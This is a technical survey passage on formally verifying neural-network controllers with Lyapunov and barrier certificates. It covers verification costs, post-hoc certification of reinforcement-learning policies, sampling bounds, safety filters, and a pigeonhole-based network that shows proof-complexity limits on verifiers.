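*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) has the clearest measurements of how the computation needed for verification grows. The method limits how steep the networks can be, which also bounds the curvature of V. The verifier can then bound a function over a whole box from the function's value and slope at the box's centre, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the box's width.

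For a smooth function of n variables, a precision δ and a curvature bound K, they show that the number of boxes is at most proportional to (nK/δ)^(n/2). A method that uses only a bound on the slope has the exponent n instead of n/2, and both bounds are exponential in n. With eight variables, making δ ten times smaller multiplies the first bound by 10⁴ and the second by 10⁸.

Their certificates also cover disturbances up to a known size, including model errors. Persistent disturbances can keep the state from settling exactly at the target, which is partly why the certificates exclude a ball around it. For the pendulum, the ball's radius is 0.3.

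The table shows verification times from the three methods.

| System | State variables | Wei and colleagues, decrease condition only | Shi and colleagues, time | Shi and colleagues, sub-boxes visited | Li and colleagues, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 0.7 s | 1.8 s | 12 | 3.6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 s | 2.7 s | 17,940 | 21 h |
| Planar drone | 6 | 8.4 min | 49 s | 154 million | 58 h (thin band only) |
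| Lidar drone | 8 | – | 0.8 h | 2.7 billion | – |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | – | – | – |

The methods certify different regions under different conditions, so it makes more sense to compare times within a column than across columns. For Lyapunov networks with two layers, the times of Wei and colleagues grow by a factor of about 48,000 between two and eight variables, or roughly six for each added variable. At that rate, a twelve-variable system would take more than a year. Adding layers also increases the time. For the cart-pole, it rose from 13 seconds with two layers to 78 seconds with four.

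Shi and colleagues have an advantage because their systems move in discrete steps. In continuous time, the rate dV/dt is the product of the gradient of V and the velocity. Li and colleagues explain that such products are hard for verifiers to bound tightly, which is one reason the proofs are so slow.

Two papers from November 2026 simplify the conditions. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses network structures that guarantee that V is positive, and checks the remaining conditions by mixed-integer programming. It tests the method on a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) trains the closed loop to match a surrogate system in which V decreases by construction.

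*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses a different kind of certificate for a drone with ten state variables. The certificate is a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance in which neighbouring trajectories move closer together. Training took 644 seconds, and the metric's network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Some simulated trajectories left the verified region and later returned, but the certificate gives no guarantee while they are outside.

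### What a success shows

Each formal proof shows that some policy for the task has a certificate a computer can check. It doesn't show that a policy chosen for other reasons has one, because training favours policies that are easy to certify. The weight penalty, the limit on steepness and the loss on certified bounds all push the networks towards functions that a verifier can bound tightly.

This pressure has a large effect. Yang and colleagues needed 1.1 hours to verify their controller for the six-variable drone. Shi and colleagues, using the same network architectures and verifier, needed only 144 seconds for theirs, even with a larger region and without the boxes saved from training. The time a proof takes thus depends heavily on which stabilising policy and Lyapunov function the training finds. For the robot arm, Wei and colleagues cut the time from 9.5 to 5.1 hours by halving the allowed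 steepness of V. Someone who must certify a policy that is already trained, as in the next section, can still choose V but not the policy.

Certifiability need not cost performance, at least compared with standard designs. Wei and colleagues tested their pendulum controller against the method of Chang, Roohi and Gao and against a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller designed from a linear approximation of the system. They simulated 200 starting states on the edge of their own certified region:

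| Controller | Control effort | Settling time | Certified share of the state space |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 354 | 11.4 s | 23% |
| Chang, Roohi and Gao | 303 | 8.5 s | 29% |
| Wei and colleagues | 256 | 9.7 s | 72% |

The new controller used the least effort but settled more slowly than the 2019 controller. All three controllers come from methods designed for stability, so the comparison does not show how much performance a certified policy loses compared with a network trained only for performance.

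### Four reasons for failure

When the loop ends without a certificate, the policy may still be stable. The remedy depends on which part of the process failed.

The template may contain no certificate. The clipped cart, for example, has no valid quadratic certificate, so training cannot find one. The requirement can also be too strict for any function in the template to satisfy. This probably happened when Yang and colleagues required V to decrease throughout the drone's box, since training succeeded once they required it only inside the certified region.

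The learner can miss a certificate that exists. When Li and colleagues ran the method of Shi and colleagues on the cart-pole, it succeeded in one run out of five. The successful run shows that the two templates together contain a certifiable pair, but the other four runs failed to find one. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, every simulated cart-pole trajectory converged after the first stage alone, yet none of the controllers passed formal verification. All of them passed after the second stage, but that stage changes the policy as well as V, so it is unclear whether the original policies had certificates of this form.

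The verifier may run out of time on a valid certificate. With the same controller and Lyapunov function for the lidar drone, α,β-CROWN stopped without a proof after 12 hours when it started from the whole box, but finished in 0.8 hours when it started from the boxes saved during training. In *Hyperlyve* (2026), a new verifier proved a candidate with 80 neurons in 1,519 seconds, while α,β-CROWN timed out.

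In an even plainer case, *SCORE* (2026) tried neural certificates with SMT solvers on stable linear systems. The solvers timed out beyond two state variables, even though the Lyapunov equation directly gives a quadratic certificate for every such system. The paper's own method handled 500 variables, but it provides a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

Finally, the policy may not stabilise the target, in which case no valid certificate exists. A trajectory that settles somewhere else proves this, whereas a state where V rises rules out only that choice of V. Li and colleagues found a fault of this kind in the published code of Chang, Roohi and Gao. To follow a curved path, a vehicle must keep steering even when it is exactly on course, but the network's structure forced its output to zero there. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and the claimed proof of convergence was invalid.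 A proof that excludes a ball around the target can miss such a fault, because the fault is most obvious at the target itself.

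## Reinforcement-learning policies certified after training

A policy and its certificate can be trained jointly only while the policy can still change, and many policies are already finished when certification begins. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm lets a network act in a simulator, assigns it a penalty at each step and adjusts its weights to reduce the total penalty. This training doesn't account for a later proof, so any certificate has to fit the policy as it is.

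### Is the value function already a certificate?

Many training algorithms produce a second network that estimates the policy's value function J. This is the total future cost from a state x, with later steps discounted by a factor g between 0 and 1. If c is the cost of one step and the policy leads from x to x₁, then x₂ and so on,

J(x) = c(x) + g·c(x₁) + g²·c(x₂) + … = c(x) + g·J(x₁).

Without discounting (g = 1), J would fall by exactly c(x) at each step. It would be the discrete-time version of Massera's integral, and a natural Lyapunov function wherever it is finite. With g below 1, solving for J(x₁) gives

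J(x₁) − J(x) = [(1 − g)·J(x) − c(x)]/g.

So J falls in a step exactly when c(x) > (1 − g)·J(x). For g = 0.99, this means J(x) must be below 100·c(x). Since (1 − g)·J(x) is a weighted average of present and future costs, J falls only where the present cost is above that average.

A good policy fails this test wherever it has to increase the cost before reducing it. Suppose a robot stands in a dead end one metre from its charger, and its cost is the squared distance to the charger. On the only route, the distance grows by a metre per step to 10 metres and then shrinks at the same rate to zero. With g = 0.99, J is about 612 at the start, while 100·c is 100. J rises to 618 and then 620 before falling, and first drops below its starting value after four steps, when it reaches 607. J is therefore not a Lyapunov function, even though no policy can do better here.

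The test can also fail because the policy really is unstable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses the system x₁ = 2x + u with cost x² + u². The optimal policy stabilises this system only if the discount factor g is above 1/3. At g = 0.3, the optimal policy lets the state grow by about 8% per step, because discounting gives distant costs too little weight to justify the control effort, yet the discounted cost J is still finite. A low discounted cost is therefore no evidence of stability. This matters because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) points out, most finite-sample guarantees in this field concern discounted reward.

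The network also only approximates J, and as with other approximated Lyapunov functions, the error can exceed the true decrease close to the target. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists the validity of certificates under such approximation among the main open problems for Lyapunov methods. However, value functions often have kinks, and these are not a problem here because the discrete-time test needs no derivatives.

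### Decrease over several steps

Long and colleagues change both the function and the condition. They add a correction to J, and they allow the sum V to rise for a while. For a horizon of M steps, they require nonnegative weights σ₁, …, σ_M, which may depend on x and average at least 1, such that

(1/M)·[σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x).

An ordinary Lyapunov function satisfies this condition with M = 1. If the weights can be chosen freely at each state, the condition requires only that V fall below its present value at some point in the next M steps. The robot's value function satisfies it with M = 4.

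The condition still proves convergence. In the version that Long and colleagues train for, the weighted average must be at most 0.98·V(x), so V is at least 2% lower at some point in the next M steps. Repeating the argument from that point shows that V approaches zero along a sequence of moments at most M steps apart. Between those moments the state cannot move far from the target, because the closed loop is continuous and a state that starts close to the target is still close to it a few steps later.

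When the weights are constant, one can turn such a V into an ordinary Lyapunov function. With M = 2 and weights 0.4 and 1.6, the function W(x) = V(x) + 0.8·V(x₁) changes in one step by 0.2·V(x₁) + 0.8·V(x₂) − V(x), which is negative by assumption. But W contains V(x₁), so it includes one step of the policy and its environment, or M − 1 steps for a general horizon M. The multi-step condition thus makes V simpler but moves the complexity into the check.

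It also means that the set where V is below some level is no longer invariant, since a trajectory may leave it and come back. To establish safety, a proof of convergence then needs a separate check that the intermediate states avoid the unsafe set.

For linear systems with quadratic cost, the correction and the weights come from matrix inequalities. In the example above, an earlier one-step test by Postoyan and colleagues proves stability only for g above 0.809. With two steps the bound drops to 0.623, and it approaches the true value of 1/3 as M grows. The one-step bound is loose because of the test rather than the value function J, since in one dimension J is a multiple of x², which is a Lyapunov function for every stable linear loop.

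For trained policies, the correction and the weights are two small neural networks. Long and colleagues applied the method to two swing-up tasks. In the first, a pendulum's motor can supply only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so the pendulum must swing back and forth to gain momentum. They tested policies from three standard training algorithms, with M = 15. In the second, a cart must swing up a pole, and they used policies from two algorithms, with M = 20. A policy from a third algorithm failed to stabilise the pole from some starts, so it could not have a certificate for the whole state space.

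The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum, outside a ball of radius 0.05 around the target, and at all 1,000,000 for the cart, outside a ball of radius 0.5. Training took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart. Nobody proved the condition between the test states, so these functions are candidate certificates, despite the word "certifying" in the paper's title.

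The formal proofs in the same paper are for controllers that Long and colleagues trained together with V. They verified these controllers with α,β-CROWN and kept the weights constant, because also verifying a weight network was too hard. Going from one step to three increased the certified region from 43 to 90 for a pendulum, but only from 103 to 114 for the six-variable drone, and verification took longer. They describe formally verifying reinforcement-learning policies as an open challenge. *MSACL* (2025) also uses a multi-step condition, but includes it in the training loss, so the condition shapes the policy instead of certifying a finished one.

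### Policies that stop just short of the goal

Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) drop the discount in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* and learn the sum of a trained policy's squared distances to the goal. Like Massera's integral, this sum is finite exactly on the region of attraction, provided that the goal is an equilibrium and nearby states converge to it exponentially fast.

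Trained policies often violate that condition. The 48 policies in the study turn or move a rigid body to a goal position, in settings with one to six state variables. Tariq and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, subtract a constant from each policy's output to make the goal an equilibrium, so even this method alters the policy slightly. After the correction, 39 policies passed a numerical stability test and nine failed. The failures included all six policies that two of the four training algorithms produced for free motion in space. These six settle near the goal without reaching it, and the correction makes the goal an unstable equilibrium.

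A policy that does not converge to the goal may still be good enough for its purpose. No Lyapunov function can prove that it converges, but a certificate might well exist for a weaker claim, for example that the body it controls ends up within a centimetre of the goal and stays there.

For 31 of the 39 policies that passed, the squared distance to the goal already worked as a candidate certificate on the whole region under study in sampled checks. For the other eight, the learned function gave a larger region than the squared distance did, by 6 to 24 percentage points for five of them. Policies trained only for reward can therefore have very simple candidate certificates, at least when the policy sets the body's motion directly and there is no inertia, as was the case here.

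Tariq and colleagues formally proved the conditions only for rotation in a plane, which has a single state variable. They proved them for all 11 closed loops of this kind using interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed bounds. In the other settings they relied on samples and a gradient search for violations. They also have a theorem that would guarantee the region without such a search, but it requires the learned function to be within 0.005 of the true sum everywhere in the region. The sum reaches 265 there, and the networks' typical error is between 0.05% and 6.7%, so no trained function is known to meet the requirement.

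In another experiment, Tariq and colleagues rotated the axes along which the actuators push, as a faulty installation might. At 30° and 40°, the old function violated its conditions in all 16 cases, making the certificate invalid, although every sampled start in the old region still reached the goal. They could compute a new certificate for the same policy, which took 2.5 to 6.7 hours when the network needed training. Estimating the region by simulation alone took 18 to 48 minutes.

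### A spacecraft that has to dock

An earlier paper, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), applies a full formal proof to a policy that began with reinforcement learning. The policy controls a 12-kilogram spacecraft that must dock with another one. The spacecraft moves in a plane, so it has four state variables, and each of its two thrust components is limited to one newton. Its speed limit becomes stricter as it gets closer to the other spacecraft.

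In simulation, reward training alone did not always produce a safe policy. Networks with two layers of 8, 16 or 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 test runs but broke a safety rule in at least 70% of them. A network with two layers of 64 neurons docked safely every time, but one with two layers of 200 was safe in only 92% of runs, so a larger network was not reliably safer.

The certificate combines a Lyapunov and a barrier function. It is a function V with two levels β < α such that

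- V ≤ β on the starting states and V ≥ α on the unsafe states;
- wherever V ≤ β and the goal is not yet reached, V falls by at least ε in the next step.

A trajectory that starts with V ≤ β can never reach α, so it stays safe. Since V has a lower bound, it can fall by ε only finitely many times, so the spacecraft must reach the goal. But the guarantee on time is very weak. Mandal and colleagues use ε = 10⁻⁷, so V could take ten million steps to fall by one unit. In simulation, the better networks docked in about 50 to 60 steps.

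The policy had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate network had two layers of 30, the smallest sizes for which the procedure finished in reasonable time. After the initial reinforcement learning, both networks were trained together on counterexamples from the verifier Marabou. The proof therefore applies to the retrained policy, and the method doesn't establish whether the original policy has a short, checkable proof of safety.

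Within a 12-hour limit, the plain certificate succeeded once in 25 attempts, for starts within 1 metre of the target in each direction. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the value of V in advance on the goal and on the unsafe states, so the network had to learn V only on the remaining states. This extended the range to 3 metres, where two of five attempts succeeded.

Chaining several certificates extends the proof to starts farther from the target. The first policy handles starts close to the target, and each later policy only has to bring the spacecraft into the region covered by the previous certificate. A chain of five covered starts within 11 metres, and the fastest run took 5.7 hours. The number of policy-certificate pairs grows with the distance, but each proof stays small. But the certified controller is now a set of five policies with a rule for switching between them.

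### A million tests without a failure

When a formal proof is infeasible, researchers usually rely on statistics. If a condition fails on an unknown share p of all states, the probability that N independent random tests find no failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). This probability is below 5% whenever p is larger than ln(20)/N, or about 3/N, so N tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N. That bound is 0.03% for the 10,000 pendulum states and 0.0003% for the million cart states. Showing that p is below one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

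The bound is attractive because it holds in any number of dimensions and for networks of any size. But a region containing a small share of the states can still be wide in every dimension. In an eight-dimensional box of side 1, a cube of side 0.2 fills only 2.6 millionths of the volume, so a million samples that all satisfy the condition cannot rule out that it fails throughout such a cube.

A more serious problem is that trajectories do not visit states at random. A stabilising policy funnels many starts through the same narrow part of the state space. If the Lyapunov condition fails there, every trajectory may encounter the failure, even though it affects a tiny share of all states. Bounding the share of bad states therefore does not bound the share of bad trajectories. Simulating N complete trajectories from random starts bounds the share of bad trajectories by 3/N, but only for the duration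 simulated. With only samples, plain simulation may be more informative than a sampled certificate.

Conformal prediction replaces the yes-or-no test with a score. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (Binny, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses it to check Lyapunov and barrier functions for motions that a robot learned from demonstrations. The score at each of N fresh random states is the largest violation of any of five conditions, and it is negative where all five hold. If the next state comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. The probability that the new score exceeds all earlier ones is therefore at most 1/(N + 1), averaged over possible samples. Unlike counting failures, this method also bounds the size of a violation, which helps if the conditions hold with some margin. The N states must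 not be used in training, or the ranks are no longer equally likely.

The scenario approach applies when the same samples also determine the certificate. For a fixed policy, the conditions on a polynomial V at a given state are linear in its coefficients, so convex optimisation can fit d coefficients to N sampled states. At most d of the samples would change the solution if removed. If we draw N + 1 samples and hold one out at random, the solution for the rest can violate the held-out sample only if that sample is one of the d that affect the solution. The average probability of a violation is therefore at most d/(N + 1). For the 5,050 coefficients of a quadratic V in 100 state variables, a million samples give a bound of about 0.5%. Fitting the weights of a neural network is not a convex problem, so this argument does not apply, and researchers need fresh samples instead.

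All three bounds assume that the states in deployment follow the same distribution as the test states. They don't apply when an adversary picks the starting state or when the simulator differs from the real system.

Sampling is much faster than a proof, though. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for finding all the inputs for which a small aircraft-control network chooses an unsafe action. The exact method took 6,352 seconds. A sampling method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. This helps in deciding where a policy needs more training, even if it proves nothing about the remaining 9.5%.

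### Following the set of reachable states

Reachability analysis can also prove safety, without searching for a certificate function. It starts with a box that contains all the starting states and computes a second box that is certain to contain every state the system can reach after one step. Repeating this gives a sequence of boxes, and if none touches the unsafe set, the policy is safe for that many steps. The boxes then serve as the certificate, since a checker can verify them one step at a time.

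The boxes tend to grow even when the set of reachable states does not. Suppose the closed loop rotates the state by 45° around the origin at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square, so after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as at the start, although no state has moved farther from the origin. Marzari and colleagues describe the same effect for neural policies, where errors in bounding the network add to it. Splitting the starting box into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds, but the computation grows exponentially, as in branch and bound.

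A finite sequence of boxes normally proves safety only for a finite time. But if a box fits inside an earlier one, the trajectories from then on stay in regions the sequence already covers, so the union of the boxes is an inductive invariant and the policy is safe forever.

Another approach copies the network once for each time step and runs a verifier on the whole chain. For the docking spacecraft, 50 steps would turn a policy of 40 neurons into a problem with 2,000. Mandal and colleagues judged that even the best verifiers could not handle this, which is one reason they turned to certificates.

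Every version of this verification problem is harder when the policy has memory, because the state of the closed loop then includes the policy's internal memory. A verifier must determine which memory contents can occur. Marzari and colleagues explain that the usual bounds include contents that no real history would produce, which causes false alarms.

### Finite abstractions and supervisors

A finite abstraction divides the state space into cells and replaces the system with a graph. An arrow leads from one cell to another if some state in the first can reach the second in one step. Because the graph contains every real transition, and usually some impossible ones, a safety proof for the graph also holds for the system. The proof is routine, since a program can compute which cells are reachable. The difficulty is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables,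 as in any grid.

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses such a graph to avoid verifying the learned network. A robot arm learns a motion from demonstrations. A standard controller cancels most of the arm's own dynamics, so that each coordinate of its hand behaves like the cart without its policy, apart from a bounded disturbance. A program uses the graph of this simple system to compute a backup controller that is guaranteed to reach the goal and avoid the obstacles. While the arm moves, a supervisor checks each command from the learned motion and replaces any that would endanger this guarantee.

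Wang and colleagues describe the general pattern as a safety filter, which consists of a fallback policy, a monitor and a rule for intervening. The combined system stays safe if it starts in a region where the fallback policy can keep it safe and the monitor rejects every action that would take it out of that region. The length of the proof then doesn't depend on the learned network, however large it is.

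However, the proof covers the combined system, not the learned policy. A cautious supervisor will unnecessarily override a safe policy that comes close to obstacles. A filter that switches abruptly can also make the motion erratic, because the policy may keep pushing towards the boundary while the fallback pushes back. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the assumed bound on disturbances, which has to cover measurement errors and everything that the simplified model of the arm leaves out.

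## A network whose safety rests on the pigeonhole principle

When a verifier runs out of time on a trained policy, it is usually unclear whether the policy has no short proof of safety or the verifier failed to find one. Complexity theory can distinguish these possibilities for networks built from a logical formula. The network below is safe for a reason that fits in one sentence, and it has a short certificate, but the standard kind of verifier needs exponentially many cases to prove it safe.

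### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

Suppose a controller reads 110 signals, each between 0 and 1, and sets the opening u of a valve that must stay shut. There are eleven pigeons and ten holes, and the signal xᵢⱼ stands for the statement that pigeon i sits in hole j. The controller opens the valve only if the signals describe an arrangement that gives every pigeon its own hole. No such arrangement exists, so the valve never opens. Each decision depends only on the current signals, so a proof for one step covers every step.

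For n + 1 pigeons and n holes, one can write the forbidden arrangement as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of statements or negated statements, called literals, of which at least one must be true:

- for each pigeon i, the clause xᵢ₁ ∨ … ∨ xᵢₙ, which gives it a hole;
- for each hole j and each pair of pigeons i and k, the clause ¬xᵢⱼ ∨ ¬xₖⱼ, which stops them from sharing it.

With n = 10 this makes 110 variables and 11 + 550 = 561 clauses.

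*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) tests each clause with one neuron, which computes max(0, 1 − the sum of the literals), where a negated literal counts as 1 − x. A pigeon's clause becomes max(0, 1 − xᵢ₁ − … − xᵢₙ), and a pair's clause becomes max(0, xᵢⱼ + xₖⱼ − 1). If all signals are 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds.

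Signals between 0 and 1 are a problem because they can make every clause neuron output 0. This happens if every signal is 1/10, since each pigeon's signals then add up to 1 and each pair's add up to only 1/5. A controller that used only these neurons would open the valve.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, a paper that introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks, tried to exclude such inputs with the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε. They required it to be at most ε and took this to force x close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets the requirement. At x = 1/10 and ε = 0.01, for example, the expression is simply 0. (Katz and colleagues repaired the construction in a later version.)

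Sälzer and Lange use max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) instead. This equals |x − ½|, which reaches ½ only at 0 and 1. Their network adds up these terms and subtracts the clause neurons:

y = Σ|xᵢⱼ − ½| − Σ(clause neurons).

For ten holes, y could reach 55 only if every signal were 0 or 1 and every clause held. The hidden layer has 2·110 + 561 = 781 neurons.

In fact y never exceeds 54. To see this, round each signal to the nearer of 0 and 1. The rounded signals must violate some clause, so all its literals are now 0. If rounding changed them by r in total, they added up to at most r before, and the clause neuron was at least 1 − r. The terms |x − ½| for the same signals also fell short of their maximum by r. The total shortfall is therefore at least 1. One more neuron completes the controller:

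u = max(0, y − 54).

The network outputs 0 for every permitted input. If the clauses were satisfiable, u would reach 1, so small numerical errors cannot make the two cases indistinguishable.

### One fact in several proof systems

A proof system is a fixed language of proofs with an efficient checker. Resolution, one of the simplest, works only with clauses and has a single rule: from C ∨ x and D ∨ ¬x, derive C ∨ D. A set of clauses has no solution exactly when this rule can produce the empty clause. With two pigeons and one hole, the clauses are x₁₁, x₂₁ and ¬x₁₁ ∨ ¬x₂₁. Resolving the third clause with x₁₁ gives ¬x₂₁, and resolving that with x₂₁ gives the empty clause.

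Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with n. Intuitively, this is because a clause can exclude particular arrangements but is poorly suited to counting pigeons.

The cutting-planes system counts easily, because its lines are linear inequalities. A proof may add inequalities and multiply them by positive whole numbers. If all coefficients share a factor, it may also divide by that factor and round the bound to a whole number. For three pigeons and one hole, the pair clauses are

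x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1,  x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1,  x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.

Their sum is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding the bound down from 1.5 gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.

More pigeons can join one at a time. Suppose the proof has shown that the first k signals for a hole add up to at most 1. Multiply this inequality by k − 1 and add the k pair inequalities that involve the next pigeon. The result is

k(x₁ + … + xₖ₊₁) ≤ 2k − 1,

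and dividing by k and rounding down again leaves a bound of 1. After n − 1 such steps, the signals for the hole add up to at most 1. Over all holes, the signals therefore add up to at most n. But the pigeons' own clauses say that they add up to at least n + 1, which is a contradiction. The whole proof needs n(n − 1) rounding steps, or 90 for ten holes.

The rounding is essential because setting every signal to 1/10 satisfies all the original inequalities. Rounding is valid only when the signals are whole numbers, but the argument that bounded y by 54 already reduces arbitrary signals to 0 and 1. Together, the two arguments form a short certificate for the network that a program can check in polynomial time.

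Frege systems allow arbitrary logical formulas as lines, much like a textbook proof. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that they have polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle, which use formulas that express counting. Stephen Cook had earlier found that resolution also has polynomial-length proofs if it may introduce new variables. His proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and if another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the hole the last pigeon left. New variables describe the new arrangement, which has one pigeon and one hole fewer, and the proof repeats this step until two pigeons remain for one hole.

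Cutting planes also have limits. Pavel Pudlák proved that cutting-planes proofs of certain formulas about cliques and colourings of graphs must be longer than polynomial.

### Which verifiers need exponentially many cases

α,β-CROWN and Marabou both use branch and bound and can split on neurons, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes. Marabou can record the resulting tree of cases as a proof, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that its size may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For the pigeonhole network, plain case splitting cannot avoid this growth.

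Splitting either of a signal's two neurons determines whether the signal is above or below ½. Before that split, the standard linear relaxation replaces |x − ½| with its upper bound of ½ for every x, so fractional signals incur no penalty. The verifier's upper bound on y therefore stays at 55 as long as some fractional arrangement satisfies the clauses and is consistent with the splits made so far.

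Such fractional arrangements remain possible through many splits. A pigeon is placed once the verifier has put one of its signals above ½. Cases that put two pigeons in the same hole close early, so we leave them out of the count. In any other case, if every unplaced pigeon still has at least two free holes, each can be divided evenly among its free holes. The signals of any two pigeons for the same hole then add up to at most 1, and the case stays open. A pigeon loses a free hole only when another pigeon takes it or when the verifier rules it out for this pigeon. Either way, the loss comes from a split in which neither side puts two pigeons in the same hole, so both sides count. At least n − 1 such splits must therefore come before any of the remaining cases can close, and the tree has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves. Splits on clause neurons do not reduce this number, because the fractional arrangements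 keep all of these neurons at 0. If the verifier also recomputes the neurons' ranges in each case, the bound falls to 2ⁿ⁻² at worst.

| Holes | Signals | Clauses | Neurons | Leaves, at least | Rounding steps in the cutting-planes proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 561 | 782 | 512 | 90 |
| 30 | 930 | 13,981 | 15,842 | 537 million | 870 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 505,101 | 525,302 | 6 × 10²⁹ | 9,900 |

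Newer verifiers also record combinations of neuron states that they have ruled out. For example, if no input makes neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, the verifier stores this conflict as a clause and skips the combination elsewhere in the search tree. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer built the verifier NeuralSAT around this idea (*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, 2023). Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues added it to Marabou for series of related questions about one network, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast (*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, 2026).

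*Extended ASP tableaux and rule redundancy in normal logic programs* (2008) summarises what is known about how much learning can help with Boolean formulas. Plain case splitting is polynomially equivalent to tree-like resolution, where a proof must derive a clause again for each use. Beame and colleagues proved that a slightly generalised form of case splitting with conflict learning is polynomially equivalent to full resolution. Learning can therefore shorten proofs considerably, but not below Haken's bound.

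A network verifier also uses linear programming, but this adds almost nothing here, even though linear programming can in general prove things that short resolution proofs cannot. In any case of the tree, propagation repeatedly takes a clause with one open literal and all others false, and makes the open literal true. If this ends without a contradiction, every clause that does not yet hold has at least two open literals, so setting all open signals to ½ satisfies it fractionally. The linear programme can therefore rule out a case only if propagation also does, and resolution can reproduce propagation with one step per signal. A proof from a verifier that splits neurons, uses the standard relaxation and learns conflicts between neuron states thus translates into a resolution proof that is at most polynomially longer. By Haken's theorem, that resolution proof is exponentially long, so the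 original proof must be too.

The bound does not cover verifiers that add cutting planes to their linear programmes, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) does. A short proof exists when cutting planes are allowed, but whether a tool finds it depends on which cuts it generates.

The example also shows that proof length depends on the weights and not only on the behaviour. The controller always outputs 0. A network with all weights zero would do the same, and its proof would be trivial. Adding u to a trained policy's output would change none of its actions, but a verifier would then also have to prove the pigeonhole principle.

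### Compact certificates for every safe network

A stronger proof system solves the pigeonhole problem. The obstacle to having a system strong enough for every safe network is that finding an unsafe input is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time.

Katz and colleagues gave the original proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves of it, membership in NP and NP-hardness. For membership, Katz and colleagues had used the unsafe input itself as the short proof. But an input consists of real numbers, and they had not shown that a short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which neurons are active, from which linear programming finds a suitable input in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time for networks with a fixed number of ReLU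 neurons, however many inputs they have.

They show that every NP problem translates into network verification by turning clauses into neurons as above, which requires only one hidden layer and one output. A deeper construction can use only zero, one positive number and one negative number for all its weights and biases. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of the paper, extends the hardness result to networks whose only activation is ReLU. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) showed that proving safety remains coNP-complete for networks only four neurons wide that run for a limited number of steps.

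The argument about stable cubic systems carries over to networks in four steps:

1. A polynomial-time program can turn any list of m clauses in N variables into a network with 2N + m + 1 neurons that is safe exactly when the clauses have no solution.
2. Suppose every safe network had a certificate of polynomial length that one fixed program could check in polynomial time.
3. The certificate for the network would then be a short proof that the clauses have no solution. To check it, one would build the network from the clauses and run the certificate checker.
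4. Every problem in coNP translates into the question whether a list of clauses has no solution. All yes-answers to coNP problems would therefore have short proofs, which means that NP = coNP.

Conversely, if NP = coNP, then every safe network has a compact certificate, because network safety is in coNP. The two statements are therefore equivalent. Cook and Reckhow proved a similar equivalence in the 1970s, showing that NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has polynomial-length proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas.

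The argument applies to any form of certificate that a program can check efficiently, including barrier functions, trees of cases and written explanations. The same program must work for all networks. For any single safe network, one could write a checker that accepts it immediately, but someone would first have to show that the checker is sound.

If NP ≠ coNP, every proof system leaves some safe networks without a compact certificate, although another system may cover those networks. These networks are worst cases, and the theorem does not imply that training ever produces one. Sälzer and Lange conclude that practically relevant classes of networks are unlikely to have efficient verification, because real networks easily meet the conditions of their theorem. This seems too strong, because a class can contain hard networks even if training mostly produces easy ones. For instance, Katz and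 colleagues proved several properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, although splitting every neuron would have given 2³⁰⁰ cases.

There is also no theorem that trained networks are easy to verify, and even formulas that nobody designed to be hard can need long proofs. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas with enough three-literal clauses per variable almost always have no solution and need exponentially long resolution proofs to show it.

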